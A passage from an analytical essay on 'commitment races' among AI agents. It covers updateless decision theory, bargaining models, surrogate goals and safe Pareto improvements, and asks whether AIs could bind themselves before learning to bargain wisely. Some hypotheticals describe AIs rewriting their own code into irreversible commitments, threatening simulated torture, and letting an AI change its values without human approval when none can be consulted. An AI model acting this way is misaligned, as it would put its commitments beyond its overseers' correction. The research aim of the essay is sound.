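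The resemblance is close enough that *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests calling the approach "commitment theory". Another writer thought that calling the policy a collection of commitments was still too weak, because the policy fixes every detail of what the agent's later selves will do.

An agent could also honour any commitment it would have made at any earlier time, instead of choosing one moment to start from. But then an opponent can exploit the agent today if any of its earlier selves would have made a foolish commitment.

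### The dilemma in Dai's UDT2

A real agent never finishes working out the consequences of what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think before it chooses a policy. Dai proposed UDT2, the second version of his updateless decision theory. To make a decision, an agent using UDT2 goes back to an earlier state of belief and briefly looks for the policy that seems best from there. It then applies this policy to everything it now knows.

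Dai found that an agent faces a problem however long it reasons before fixing its policy. If it reasons for a long time, it works out what others have committed to, and its best policy is then to yield to them. Others can foresee this and commit. If it stops early, its policy can't depend on their choices in this way, but the policy may be foolish.

In the division of 100 units, suppose A thinks briefly and puts the chance that B has committed at 5 per cent, when more careful thought would have put it at 50 per cent. A firm demand for 60 is worth 54.5 units by A's estimate, but only 5 by the better one. If A had thought for longer and B had foreseen this, B would have committed and A would have ended up with 40. A can't tell at this early stage that its estimate is so far off, so it makes the demand its policy because 54.5 looks better than 40.

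Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses a logical inductor to make the early choice. This is an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and improves these probabilities as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the result to choose a policy for how to use what the inductor finds when it runs for longer. The agent can therefore still use most of its later knowledge, but Dai's dilemma applies to the length of the first run. Demski doubted that his method would lead to the kind of insight a real solution would give.

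*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* describes the case for choosing later. An early plan may be too rigid for a situation that nobody thought of when making it. Under certain assumptions, logical inductors come to believe that it's better to think longer before deciding, for the same mathematical reason that it's worth checking the forecast before deciding whether to take an umbrella. But the post adds that all the interesting philosophy lies in those assumptions. The umbrella argument fails in a commitment race because other agents respond to how long this one is going to think.

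Going back to an earlier state of belief also raises a question about values. One critic of UDT2 found it suspicious that the earlier self is supposed to have exactly the same preferences despite having less information and less time to think. If an agent goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is, it's hard to see how it could know what it cares about.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai listed the extension of commitment races into logical time as an open problem. He wrote that it wasn't clear how to make the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness work, and that he was no longer sure his theory was on the right track. In his view, this line of work had replaced one big open problem in decision theory with many.

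*Open-minded updatelessness*, published the same year, eases one side of the dilemma by letting an agent revise its policy when it thinks of something new. This would help A if it had never imagined that B might commit, but not if it had considered the possibility and put the chance at 5 per cent instead of 50.

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness can't remove the underlying trade-off. An updateless agent does what looks best according to its early beliefs, but the world is so complex that those beliefs will miss a great deal, especially about other agents. Soto accepts that it helps if the early beliefs allow for their own gaps, but thinks an agent would have to stop updating long before it knew enough to commit permanently. Agents that started with different beliefs might also adopt policies that clash.

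A reader of Soto's argument proposed designing agents that no information can harm. Each agent would be programmed to first try to agree with its counterpart on a policy that was good for both. If this failed, the agent would make sure its counterpart got slightly less than it would have under the policy the agent considered best for both. The counterpart would then have a reason to cooperate, and would gain nothing by committing to an aggressive demand. This extends the idea behind Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers.

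Soto replied that an agent is completely safe from information only if it never benefits from binding itself, and he was fairly sure that only complete updatelessness could achieve this. He thought many subjects might still be safe enough to think about in practice. The reader acknowledged that the programs can agree only if they have compatible ideas of what is good for both.

### Two agents that each believe they are earlier

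If A and B both believe they are logically earlier, each expects the other to adapt, and they can make incompatible commitments without either seeing the other move. An example comes from a discussion of surrogate goals, which are things an agent deliberately comes to care about so that others will threaten them instead of what it really values.

In the example, bandits rob caravans at gunpoint. A caravan credibly commits to treating toy foam-dart guns like real ones. Its guards will resist a toy gun as often as a real one, and anyone hit by a dart will play dead until the robbery is over. The bandits can then rob the caravan just as successfully with toy guns, and nobody gets killed.

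One participant objected that this changes the caravan's incentives. The table shows the payoffs the participants used for the caravan's owner.

| | Guards resist | Guards give in |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits bring toy guns | 9 | 4 |
| Bandits bring real guns | −2 | 3 |

The owner does better if the guards give in to real guns but resist toy ones. If the owner can give the guards only one instruction, and more than half the bandits bring toy guns, the owner should tell the guards always to resist. So an owner who expects the bandits to respond to the commitment will secretly want more resistance than before.

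The outcome depends on whose decision is logically earlier. If the bandits' choice of weapon depends on the owner's decision, the owner can make the guards tougher and still expect toy guns. If the owner's decision depends on the bandits' choice, the bandits can refuse to use toy guns if the guards are made tougher, and the owner has to leave the guards as they were. But if each side thinks its own decision comes first, the owner makes the guards tougher, the bandits bring real guns, and people get shot.

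Another participant replied that the commitment is meant to prevent the owner from making the guards tougher. The owner should commit to the level of resistance that would have been right in a world without toy guns, the participant argued, and the bandits should put away their real guns only in return for this stronger commitment. The objector agreed that this would work but had no idea how anyone could make such a commitment, because a world in which nobody had thought of the scheme might be so different. It might be more realistic for a very powerful AI system. In the caravan example, even a measure meant to make conflict harmless gives each side another commitment to try to make first.

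### Thinking less, and whether others will do the same

An agent that benefits from stopping early might still hesitate if it expects similar agents to do the same. Dai later found this remark in the discussions of 2009.

Suppose A regards its own choice as evidence of B's. It thinks B will make the same choice with probability *c*, and the opposite choice otherwise. If A commits early to 60, it expects 60(1 − *c*) − 50*c* = 60 − 110*c* units. If A waits, it expects 50*c* + 40(1 − *c*) = 40 + 10*c*. Waiting is better whenever *c* is above 1/6. If A is 90 per cent sure that B will choose as it does, it expects 49 units from waiting and minus 39 from committing.

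Agents built from the same design could have good reason to think this way. But an agent that knows it is different can take advantage of the others' belief that it is similar. Dai describes a group of agents that all cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each expects its partner to be like itself. One agent changes so that it always betrays, and the others can't tell which one it is. They still cooperate, since any partner is probably like them, so the agent that changed does better. It also has a reason to avoid becoming like them again.

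### Refusing to simulate before committing

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes that agents finish their commitments before they simulate each other. It illustrates the danger of simulating first with a story set in 2050, in which people use a friendly superintelligence to simulate alternative histories. In some of these simulations, they find a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips. It has foreseen that someone would simulate it, and it threatens to simulate them in turn and torture them unless they make paperclips. Shutting down the simulation might not end the threat, because a similar system may exist elsewhere in the universe. The people check the paperclip maximizer's code, see that it will carry out the threat, and give in.

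If they had first bound themselves never to yield to such threats, the paperclip maximiser would have had no reason to threaten them. But if both sides bind themselves without looking, their demands may conflict. The post therefore adds a rule to limit the damage.

Suppose each side commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each will destroy anything above 49 per cent that the other takes, plus another half a point for every point its own final share falls below 51. Both end up with 47 per cent. In general, when both sides make the same demand above half, each side's share falls three points below 50 for every point the demand exceeds 50. If both demand 60, each gets 20 per cent and the rest is destroyed. That's a large loss, but much smaller than in the original example, where both ended at minus 50.

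The further punishment is meant to discourage excessive demands. Without it, one side could ask for 70 per cent in the hope that the other had asked for only 30. If it was wrong, it would still get everything the other had been willing to leave it. With the further punishment, it gets less than that. For example, if one side demands 60 per cent and the other 50, the first gets 40 per cent instead of 50, and the second gets 30 instead of 40.

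All this requires agents to avoid learning about each other too soon. According to the post, this would be easy, because intelligent agents come from complicated processes such as evolution, and another agent can decline to simulate them. But A doesn't need a detailed simulation to guess that a cautious opponent will ask for about half and a stubborn one for more.

The possibly fatal flaw that the author later reported concerns agents willing to yield to an opponent that became immovable without knowing this would benefit it. Another participant had already argued that refusing such an opponent can still have a purpose, because the refusal is directed at whoever decided to become immovable, even if only the immovable result is left to bargain with. If many bargainers made themselves immovable and hid how it happened, others would start to suspect every immovable opponent and refuse them all.

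The author thought this might better explain how races could end fairly. But the refusal would have to influence opponents that may be too simple to simulate the refuser. The author suggested that a complex agent's decisions might be built from simpler algorithms, some of which a simpler opponent could imagine. That is possible, but the refuser would then be influencing the opponent before either has committed, which the original proposal was meant to prevent.

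### Whether sophistication would become another race

Yudkowsky expects that agents above some minimum level of sophistication won't compete over who can reason one step further. His critic didn't dispute that superintelligences could behave this way, but saw no reason why most would. An agent has to decide whether to shape the other's incentives or respond to the incentives the other has set up. Which looks better depends on its early beliefs. A young superintelligence that thinks most others are simulating it and will adapt to what they find has a reason to be stubborn. It may also avoid checking this belief, because finding out it was wrong would lower its bargaining power. Two such agents could keep their mistaken beliefs until they meet.

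Another participant suspected that the real disagreement was about whether all superintelligent agents would come to make decisions in the same way and expect each other to do so. This participant saw a fair chance that they wouldn't, since well-informed people still disagree about what counts as doing well in the standard puzzles of decision theory.

Yudkowsky later agreed with Dai that there was a basic structural issue he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution would need. His argument is good evidence that agents which share such a solution wouldn't race each other, but weaker evidence that agents with different solutions wouldn't.

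### Programs that can read each other's code

Some of these problems arise only if acausal interaction is real. The paperclip maximiser has never been in contact with the people it threatens, so its threat works only if they believe that it exists somewhere and will simulate them. The constant pressure that Kokotajlo described, from many unseen parties observing an agent's thoughts, also requires acausal interaction to be real.

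Prediction and simulation can also give an agent an advantage in ordinary dealings. Someone about to negotiate with a commercial AI assistant could buy access to the same assistant and test demands on it first. The demand they made would then depend on the assistant's policy, whichever side spoke first. They would find out if the assistant usually gave in, and would have a reason to ask for less if it was firm.

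*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* considers programs that can read each other's source code while choosing what to do. If each program simulates the other before choosing, both will run forever, because each simulation contains another simulation. Programs can avoid this by searching for proofs instead. A program called FairBot cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each finds such a proof, and both cooperate. Neither choice comes logically first, because each depends on the other.

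A slight change to the program can reverse the result. RaifBot betrays only if it can prove that the other program will betray, and otherwise cooperates. Two RaifBots betray each other because each proves that the other will betray, even though their rule sounds more generous. Cooperation and betrayal can each be self-fulfilling, and how a program searches for proofs determines which one it finds. The post concludes that designers have to tell their programs which outcome they prefer.

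In the division of 100 units, A's designer would prefer the outcome in which A gets 60, and B's designer would prefer the one in which B gets 60. Reading each other's code doesn't settle which outcome the programs should look for. The post suggests that the programs take some safe default action if they can't agree. That would prevent a fight if both defaults were modest, such as accepting an even split. But a designer who expected a modest default from the other side could give her own program a firm demand.

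Software can already do some of the necessary analysis. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the winning program, Mayhem, found and repaired flaws in other programs without human help. Mayhem built a formal model of each program and traced the different ways the program could run. Proving how a negotiating AI will respond to any possible demand is likely to be much harder than finding flaws in ordinary software.

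Even if programs could analyze each other perfectly, their designers could still race to commit first, because the programs can examine each other only after they are written. One of Yudkowsky's critics points out that agents lack common knowledge about each other when they choose their programs. A designer who expects the other program to read hers and adapt has a reason to commit hers to demanding 60 before she sees the other one. If the other designer does the same, the demands will be incompatible, and each program will carry out its own despite having read the other's correctly.

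## How incompatible demands lock agents into war

The fifth premise of the commitment race argument is that agents who commit without knowing each other's commitments can make incompatible ones, and may then be unable to undo them. This possibility is hard to deny, since two drivers playing chicken can both throw out their steering wheels. It becomes a serious worry only if careful agents could plausibly end up in this position and couldn't get out once they saw what had happened.

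### Two ideas of bullying

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* gives an example in which two AGIs go to war without either being greedy. Each thinks briefly about game theory and commitment races, then rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and end up in an all-out war that neither can leave.

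Both solutions measure each party's gain relative to what it would get if the talks failed. Nash's rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule first finds the most each party could gain from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than having no deal. It then gives each party the same fraction of its own maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

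Suppose A and B can agree on any pair of payoffs on or below the lines joining (0, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 0), where A's payoff is listed first. Each could get at most 10. If the talks fail, both get 0.

| Rule | A gets | B gets | Product | A's share of its maximum | B's share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 | 8 | 48 | 60% | 80% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.67 | 6.67 | 44.4 | 67% | 67% |

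Nash's rule selects (6, 8) because any move away from it would take a larger percentage from one party than it gave the other. Giving A one more unit would take two from B, which is a 17 per cent gain for A and a 25 per cent loss for B. Giving B one more unit would take three from A, which is half of what A has. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives A more than 6, because at (6, 8) A gets a smaller share of its maximum than B does.

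Two intelligent agents could disagree about which rule is right. Suppose A can no longer get more than 7. Both outcomes in the table are still available, and Nash's rule still picks (6, 8). But A's maximum has fallen, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now picks about (5.68, 8.11). A defender of Nash can ask why A should lose a unit because A lost options that neither rule would have picked. A defender of Kalai and Smorodinsky can answer that A's prospects have become worse, so A has less to claim.

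If A follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and insists on 6.67, while B follows Nash and insists on 8, no outcome satisfies both. If A gets 6.67, B can get at most 6.67, and if B gets 8, A can get at most 6. They each get 0, even before either starts punishing the other. A could have prevented this by giving up 0.67 units, or B by giving up 1.33.

If A and B had held each other's views, A would have asked for only 6 and B for 6.67, and either row of the table would have satisfied them both. The two rules also agree whenever the possible payoffs are symmetrical. So this disagreement leads to war only when each agent holds the view that favours it, though an agent that lets its interests influence its theory will tend to hold that view.

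The war also depends on the commitments being absolute. Under Yudkowsky's policy of occasionally refusing unfair demands, A would accept B's demand for 8 slightly less than 83 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo's AGIs never accept, because they committed to their rules before meeting anyone with different rules.

Stastny and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, produced a small version of this problem with learning agents. The agents played simple games with several cooperative outcomes, some better for one player and some better for the other. Each agent had a welfare function, a formula for how good an outcome is for the players together. One such formula adds up the payoffs, and another also penalises inequality. Agents with the same welfare function could cooperate, but agents with different ones often failed to, because each could treat the other's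 idea of cooperation as an offence to punish. Agents did better if they could switch between norms, although this can make an agent easier to exploit. Because the researchers built the disagreement into the agents, the experiments are evidence that such a disagreement can prevent cooperation, but little evidence about whether advanced AI systems would have one.

### Demands that cross on the way

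In DiGiovanni's case, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent. Their demands clash if each AI commits before it can verify what the other has done, even if the two don't disagree about anything.

This happens more often when the two AIs act closer together. Suppose verifying a demand takes an hour, and each AI commits at a random moment in the same 24 hours unless it has already verified the other's demand. Both will then commit about 8 per cent of the time. If they hurry and both act within the same two hours, this rises to 75 per cent. A race therefore makes clashes more likely by crowding the commitments together, even if neither AI demands more. If verification took one minute instead of an hour, the 75 per cent would fall to under 2 per cent.

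These invented figures describe rather careless AIs, since neither considers that the other's demand may already be on its way. An agent that understood the delay would sometimes hold back.

### How often well-informed agents would collide

Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units and choose simultaneously whether to commit to demanding 60, and that each knows how likely the other is to commit. This game of Chicken has two equilibria in which only one agent commits, and a third in which each commits with some probability *p*.

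Let *c* be the amount of existing property each agent loses in a war, on top of the prize. An agent will leave the choice to chance only if committing and staying free are equally good:

60(1 − *p*) − *cp* = 50(1 − *p*) + 40*p*

This gives *p* = 10/(50 + *c*). For a demand of 90, which leaves the other agent 10, the same reasoning gives *p* = 40/(50 + *c*).

| Demand | Property each loses in a war | Chance that each commits | Chance of war |
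|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 10% | 1% |
| 60 | 500 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 90 | 50 | 40% | 16% |
| 90 | 500 | 7.3% | 0.5% |

When war would do more damage, it becomes rare enough that the agents lose less to it on average. With demands of 60, each agent loses an average of 1 unit to the risk of war when *c* is 50, but only about 0.18 units when *c* is 500. Well-informed agents would therefore almost never fight a ruinous war over a small advantage. This is a problem for anyone who expects such wars to be common, but less of one for Kokotajlo, who doesn't claim that disaster is the default. The agents also run a much bigger risk when they have more to win, as with demands of 90.

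The low figures depend on accurate beliefs. If a war would destroy 500 units of each agent's property, but both think it would destroy 50, they will fight 30 times as often as they would if they knew the truth. The agents also can't tell from the payoffs which equilibrium they are in. If each expects to be the only one that commits, both will commit and they will fight every time.

People can learn to avoid incompatible demands. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena divide 12 euros in pairs over 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. One student in each pair proposed a division and the other could refuse it, in which case the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In a version played by 96 of the students, both members of a pair first committed to the least they would accept, at the same time and with no way to back out.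 By the last rounds, nearly all of them committed to 5 or 6 euros, and almost every pair reached agreement. Agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the game without commitments.

Because a proposer could fall back on 2 euros, both the Nash rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would have given the proposer 7 and the responder 5. A proposer who insisted on 7 would have clashed with a responder who insisted on half. The students mostly avoided this by settling on an equal split, which was more obvious than the 7–5 split.

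This is encouraging, but the students had practice. In the version where both could commit, the chance of agreement rose by about 2 percentage points a round as the students saw what happened to ambitious demands. An AI that binds itself permanently gets no practice rounds, and what it is bargaining over may not have an obvious halfway point. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a less reassuring experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders made much the same commitments whether or not they knew what the proposer had committed to.

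### Commitments that sometimes fail

All the commitments so far have held once made. Economists have mostly studied bargainers who try to commit and may fail. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Vincent Crawford's 1982 model was the first formal treatment. In it, two bargainers announce their demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer privately learns the cost of backing down, which is either zero or more than the whole prize. A bargainer with the high cost never backs down, so each may make an aggressive demand in the hope of being stuck with it while the other is free to give way.

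Crawford showed that such bargainers can fail to reach a deal, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of this when the chance of a high cost is small. Dutta reached similar results in a slightly simpler version of the model. If *q* is the chance that a bargainer faces the high cost, there is always an equilibrium in which talks fail with probability *q*². When *q* is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. Even when *q* is nine in ten, the bargainers can make incompatible demands and so lose the prize 81 per cent of the time.

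Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found an even bleaker result in 2008. In their model, each attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability *q*, whatever the bargainers have demanded. If attempts reduce a bargainer's payoff only slightly and sometimes fail, both sides try to claim everything and end in conflict with probability *q*². If attempts never fail, either side could get everything, or there could be a high chance of conflict.

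A version of the 100 units example shows why unreliable commitments are tempting. Each agent can try to commit to demanding all 100 units, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If only one attempt succeeds, the other agent gives way and gets nothing. If neither succeeds, they get 50 units each, and if both succeed, all 100 are lost. The table shows A's expected payoff.

| | B tries to commit | B doesn't try |
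|---|---|---|
| A tries to commit | 50 − 50*q*² | 50 + 50*q* |
| A doesn't try | 50 − 50*q* | 50 |

Since *q*² is smaller than *q*, each agent does better by trying, whatever the other does. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, not Chicken. Two agents that understood the situation perfectly would still both try, although both would be better off if neither did.

In this table, a clash destroys only the prize. If it also destroys *c* units of each agent's property, A does better by trying, whatever B does, only while *q* is below 50/(50 + *c*). When *c* is 50, the limit is 50 per cent, so agents whose attempts work 40 per cent of the time will both try, and they will fight 16 per cent of the time. When *c* is 500, the limit is one in eleven, and the chance of war below it is less than 1 per cent. Above the limit, the agents are back in Chicken. An AI with an unreliable way of binding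 itself might therefore be more willing to gamble than one with a perfect method, though it still has reason to hold back if war would be terrible.

Dutta objected that a commitment's chance of success shouldn't be fixed in advance, because whether someone backs down depends on what they are offered. If A demands 90 of 100 units, B gives up only 10 by refusing, so B is more likely to hold out. Dutta therefore modeled bargainers whose penalties for backing down could take any value in a range. Both bargainers learn these penalties almost exactly after announcing their demands. In equilibrium, neither demands the whole prize. If both face the same penalty, they never end in disagreement. If their penalties are independent, disagreement disappears as long as high penalties are likely enough.

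He had political disputes in mind. When the campaigner Anna Hazare and the Indian government made incompatible demands about an anti-corruption bill, neither could be sure at first which way public opinion would go. The campaign then drew enormous support, so everyone could see that Hazare would lose more by backing down than the government would. The government gave way.

AI systems might resemble either kind of bargainer. A company's negotiating assistant that can back down, but only by damaging the company's reputation, is much like the Indian government. But an AI that has edited its code so that it can't accept less than 60 will still refuse if the other side raises its offer to 55. It is closer to the bargainers of Crawford, Ellingsen and Miettinen, for whom conflict is hard to avoid.

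When there are more than two parties, the outcome also depends on whether the others can reach a deal without a holdout. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some threshold, and each declaration binds with a given probability. If a deal needs everyone's consent, there is always an equilibrium that wastes part of what the players could have shared. Under any majority rule, even one that requires a large majority, every equilibrium is efficient because the others can agree without a stubborn player. AI systems that could each start a war alone would not have this protection.

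### Why the parties can't simply stop

War between rational parties is puzzling because it harms both sides. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that under very broad conditions there is some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over 100 units, and each side would lose 10 units in the fighting whoever won. A expects 50 units from fighting and B expects 30, so both would do better with any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70. To explain a war, we therefore need to know what kept the two sides from reaching one of these settlements, not just that the leaders who started it thought it was worth fighting.

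Fearon found two convincing answers. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. He was less persuaded by a third, that some issues can't be divided, because states can usually make side payments, link one dispute to another or take turns.

A commitment race has more in common with Fearon's problem of private information than with his problem of trust. It can look like the reverse of the trust problem because the agents have bound themselves too well. But an agent that can still give way has a reason to claim that it can't, so neither side can rely on what the other says about its commitments. By the time they learn the truth, both may have committed. A settlement that both would prefer still exists, but each has already destroyed its ability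 to accept it.

Being able to release each other from their commitments might not prevent the war. If A and B have both committed to 60, both would gain by cancelling their demands and splitting the prize evenly. But if each can cancel its demand alone, the demand hardly binds it. If cancelling requires the other's consent, either can withhold consent until it gets better terms, and then they are bargaining over the same 100 units again, with the same war if they fail.

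Among people, commitments often wear out. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers whose commitments lapse at random and who can then make new ones. They begin with incompatible demands and hold out until one side's commitment lapses, when they reach a deal. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse sooner. In the model in Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, bargainers agree at once if they lose something by conceding and never stick to a plan that both would rather renegotiate.

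Much of the danger comes from the permanence of the commitments. Two trade unions or governments with incompatible demands may waste months, but they can usually still make a deal afterwards. Fatigue or a lost election can end a human standoff, but neither would remove a commitment written into an AI's code. That commitment might still be less permanent than the AI intended, for instance if its operators can restore an older version, and the result would then be a damaging delay rather than an endless war. The fifth premise applies in full only to agents whose commitments nobody can reverse in time.

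### Making a clash less costly

Safe Pareto improvements are based on the idea that agents who can't be relied on to avoid incompatible demands might at least arrange for a clash to do less damage. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version in unpublished work in 2016, the surrogate goals that the caravan owner used against bandits. Tobias Baumann wrote the first blog post about surrogate goals in 2017 and gave them their name. Oesterheld later developed the more general and formal idea of safe Pareto improvements.

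Formally, let **p** stand for the programs the agents would otherwise have used, and **f**(**p**) for the same programs after some change. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if every agent does at least as well under **f**(**p**) as under **p**, for every **p** in the range considered. It is called "safe" because this last condition lets agents know that the change won't hurt them even if they are unsure how they would have bargained.

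In DiGiovanni's example, A and B are negotiating over what values to give a successor AI. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. A's program demands a 50 per cent share of the successor's values no matter what. B's program demands 80 per cent and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so A refuses and B sets off the device.

A and B could replace these programs with what DiGiovanni calls renegotiation programs, which work as follows.

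1. Each program makes its original demand, 50 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B.
2. If the other side isn't using a renegotiation program, each acts exactly as it would have before, and B still sets off the device if A refuses.
3. If both are using renegotiation programs and their demands clash, each proposes that they attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices.
4. If the proposals match, they do this.

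The result is still a possibly terrible conflict, but both prefer it to the device. They reached it without agreeing whether 50 or 80 per cent was fair, and neither became easier to exploit, because neither had to lower its demand. This would help Kokotajlo's AGIs too, because one could go on believing that Nash's bargaining solution is fair and the other that Kalai and Smorodinsky's is. In another version, the agents simulate the war they would have fought and abide by the result. DiGiovanni mentions two historical precedents, single combat and counting coup, the practice among some Native American peoples of winning honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. He notes that these cases differ from the AI case in important ways.

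### What could make an agent refuse

Every agent may be unwilling to adopt a change that would benefit them all once everyone had adopted it. This is because agents may demand more if clashes are less harmful, much as people may take less care if they have insurance.

In a 2024 paper, DiGiovanni and colleagues gave conditions under which agents would each choose to take part in an arrangement that leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely. When two demands for 60 clash, the arrangement would give each agent at least 40 units instead of minus 50. If both agents still committed one time in ten, as in the equilibrium described earlier, their average payoff would rise from 49 units to 49.9.

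But if an agent gets 40 whether it clashes or gives way, committing to 60 no longer carries any risk. The agent gets 60 if the other hasn't committed, and 40 if it has, the same as for giving way. If both agents reason like this, both always commit, and if they get only the guaranteed minimum, each ends up with 40. That's far better than war, but worse than their average before anyone made war less destructive.

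Agents will therefore want some assurance that the others won't raise their demands. DiGiovanni discusses two versions. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. For example, an agent might decide to demand 60 per cent whether or not the other side takes part, but only because it expects the other side to take part. If it would have demanded 50 per cent had it known the other side would refuse, it meets the first condition but fails the second. Researchers don't yet agree on whether the second condition is necessary.

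The 2024 result also rests on assumptions that might not hold in a race, such as that the agents choose their programs independently. An agent that could broadcast its commitment first might hope to influence what the others choose. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but says he and his colleagues still have to check this more precisely.

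Another assumption concerns how agents that stay out of the arrangement bargain with those that take part. A might worry that B will refuse to take part and then bargain harder against anyone who does. A can offer the milder outcome only to agents that don't do this, which gives B less reason to try it. But B might bargain harder against everyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, without examining the terms. DiGiovanni also says that one of the published algorithms needs reworking because it offers its fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

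Each agent must also be able to check how the other's program would have behaved in other circumstances. A can see that B demands 80 per cent, but it needs to know whether B would have demanded only 60 from someone without a renegotiation program. A might be able to tell by reading B's code, if the code is simple enough. Surrogate goals might make the check easier, since the other side would perhaps only need to verify that an agent had changed its goals and handed over its decisions.

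Finally, the agents might insist on different improvements. If A will accept only a simulated war and B only a coin toss, they face the original bargaining problem again. They can reduce this risk if each offers a set of acceptable outcomes, none of them better for the other side than getting everything it demanded. An agent then does no better by clashing on purpose than by having its demand accepted.

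### How early commitments could rule out the remedy

An agent can rule out a safe Pareto improvement without meaning to. If B's code sets off the device whenever anyone refuses B's demand for 80 per cent, with no exception for a renegotiation program, A's willingness to renegotiate can't help. B may have written that code before it had heard of renegotiation programs, because the commitment race gives it a reason to commit early.

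People could make the same mistake on an AI's behalf. DiGiovanni imagines developers who, as a sensible precaution against misalignment, forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to give approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could prevent this by letting the AI adopt surrogate goals without approval when it is impossible to consult a human. This exception would have little downside, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

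Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has reason to keep its demands moderate. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that its successor's surrogate goal will absorb the threats, can demand more without risking anything it currently cares about. Other agents will expect this and may refuse to take part.

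Someone therefore has to secure the option of safe Pareto improvements before hasty commitments remove it. DiGiovanni thinks it likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that advanced AIs will use these improvements by default. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and hopes to draw up a short checklist of risk factors for developers and AI systems to consult. DiGiovanni concedes that a checklist might do little if most of the danger comes from the general dynamics of commitment races, which are hard to influence.

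## Whether skill at committing will outrun bargaining wisdom

A checklist helps only agents that consult it before they commit. According to the sixth premise of the commitment race argument, AI systems might not do so, because they may become able to bind themselves before they have the judgement to do it well. This could happen because the premise involves three separate abilities, which a system may learn at different speeds.

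### Three abilities

Binding oneself is largely an engineering problem. An AI system has to edit its own code, or set up a subagent that can't depart from its instructions, and then let others verify that it has done so. Strategic reasoning is the ability to work out what other agents want and how they will respond. Bargaining wisdom is good judgement about which commitments to make, and when to make them or hold off.

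Developers can quickly and easily test whether a system can bind itself. If a subagent is supposed to refuse anything below 60 units, they can offer it 55 a thousand times and see whether it ever accepts. Players also get plenty of feedback on their strategic reasoning, since they soon find out whether they predicted an opponent's next move correctly.

Agents learn much less from experience about bargaining wisely than about committing. Suppose a certain kind of commitment gains an agent 10 units 99 times out of 100 and loses it 5,000 units the other time. The agent loses about 40 units per commitment on average. But after 50 such commitments, there is still a 61 per cent chance that all of them have succeeded, in which case any training that rewards success will have made the agent more inclined to commit. When the disastrous loss does happen, there may be nobody left to learn from it.

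Simulation could supply the missing lessons, because an AI can lose a thousand simulated wars in training without hurting anyone. But what it learns depends on its simulated opponents. Suppose A trains by bargaining over how to divide 100 units, in a population where one agent in 20 commits to demanding 60. A gets more by committing in that population, so it learns to commit. B learns the same thing in a separate but similar population. Each has learned the right lesson about its training opponents, but when A and B meet, they fight. DiGiovanni makes the general point that nobody can call one way of bargaining more effective than another without specifying the opponents it will face.

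It can also be unclear what counts as a mistake. In 2025 DiGiovanni imagined two copies of an AI discussing whether to trade with superintelligences in other universes. The AI has good values and is as capable as possible at everything with objective feedback. One copy puts the probability that these superintelligences decide as it does at 0.213, and defends its method by saying that it has worked before. The other objects that principles of reasoning can't be said to "work", since they are the standard for judging what works. They consider following an idealised version of their developers' views, but can't work out what "idealised" means.

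DiGiovanni admits the story is a caricature. But an agent deciding whether to commit does have to form beliefs about agents it has never met and choose a decision theory. Those choices partly determine what the agent would consider a catastrophic error, so it can't simply check them against results.

The three abilities are still connected. A system that predicts its opponents well will foresee more clashes, and well-informed agents rarely fight ruinous wars over small gains. Better strategic reasoning should therefore improve judgement somewhat. The sixth premise requires only that this improvement may be too small or come too late. The premise could also fail if the ability to bind came last. An AI whose operators can restore an older version can't bind itself very firmly, and they might keep that power until long after the AI understands bargaining.

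### Whether capable agents would find a way out

Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents get caught in commitment races. He is suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first must get nine dollars out of ten, and the same suspicion led him to invent timeless decision theory.

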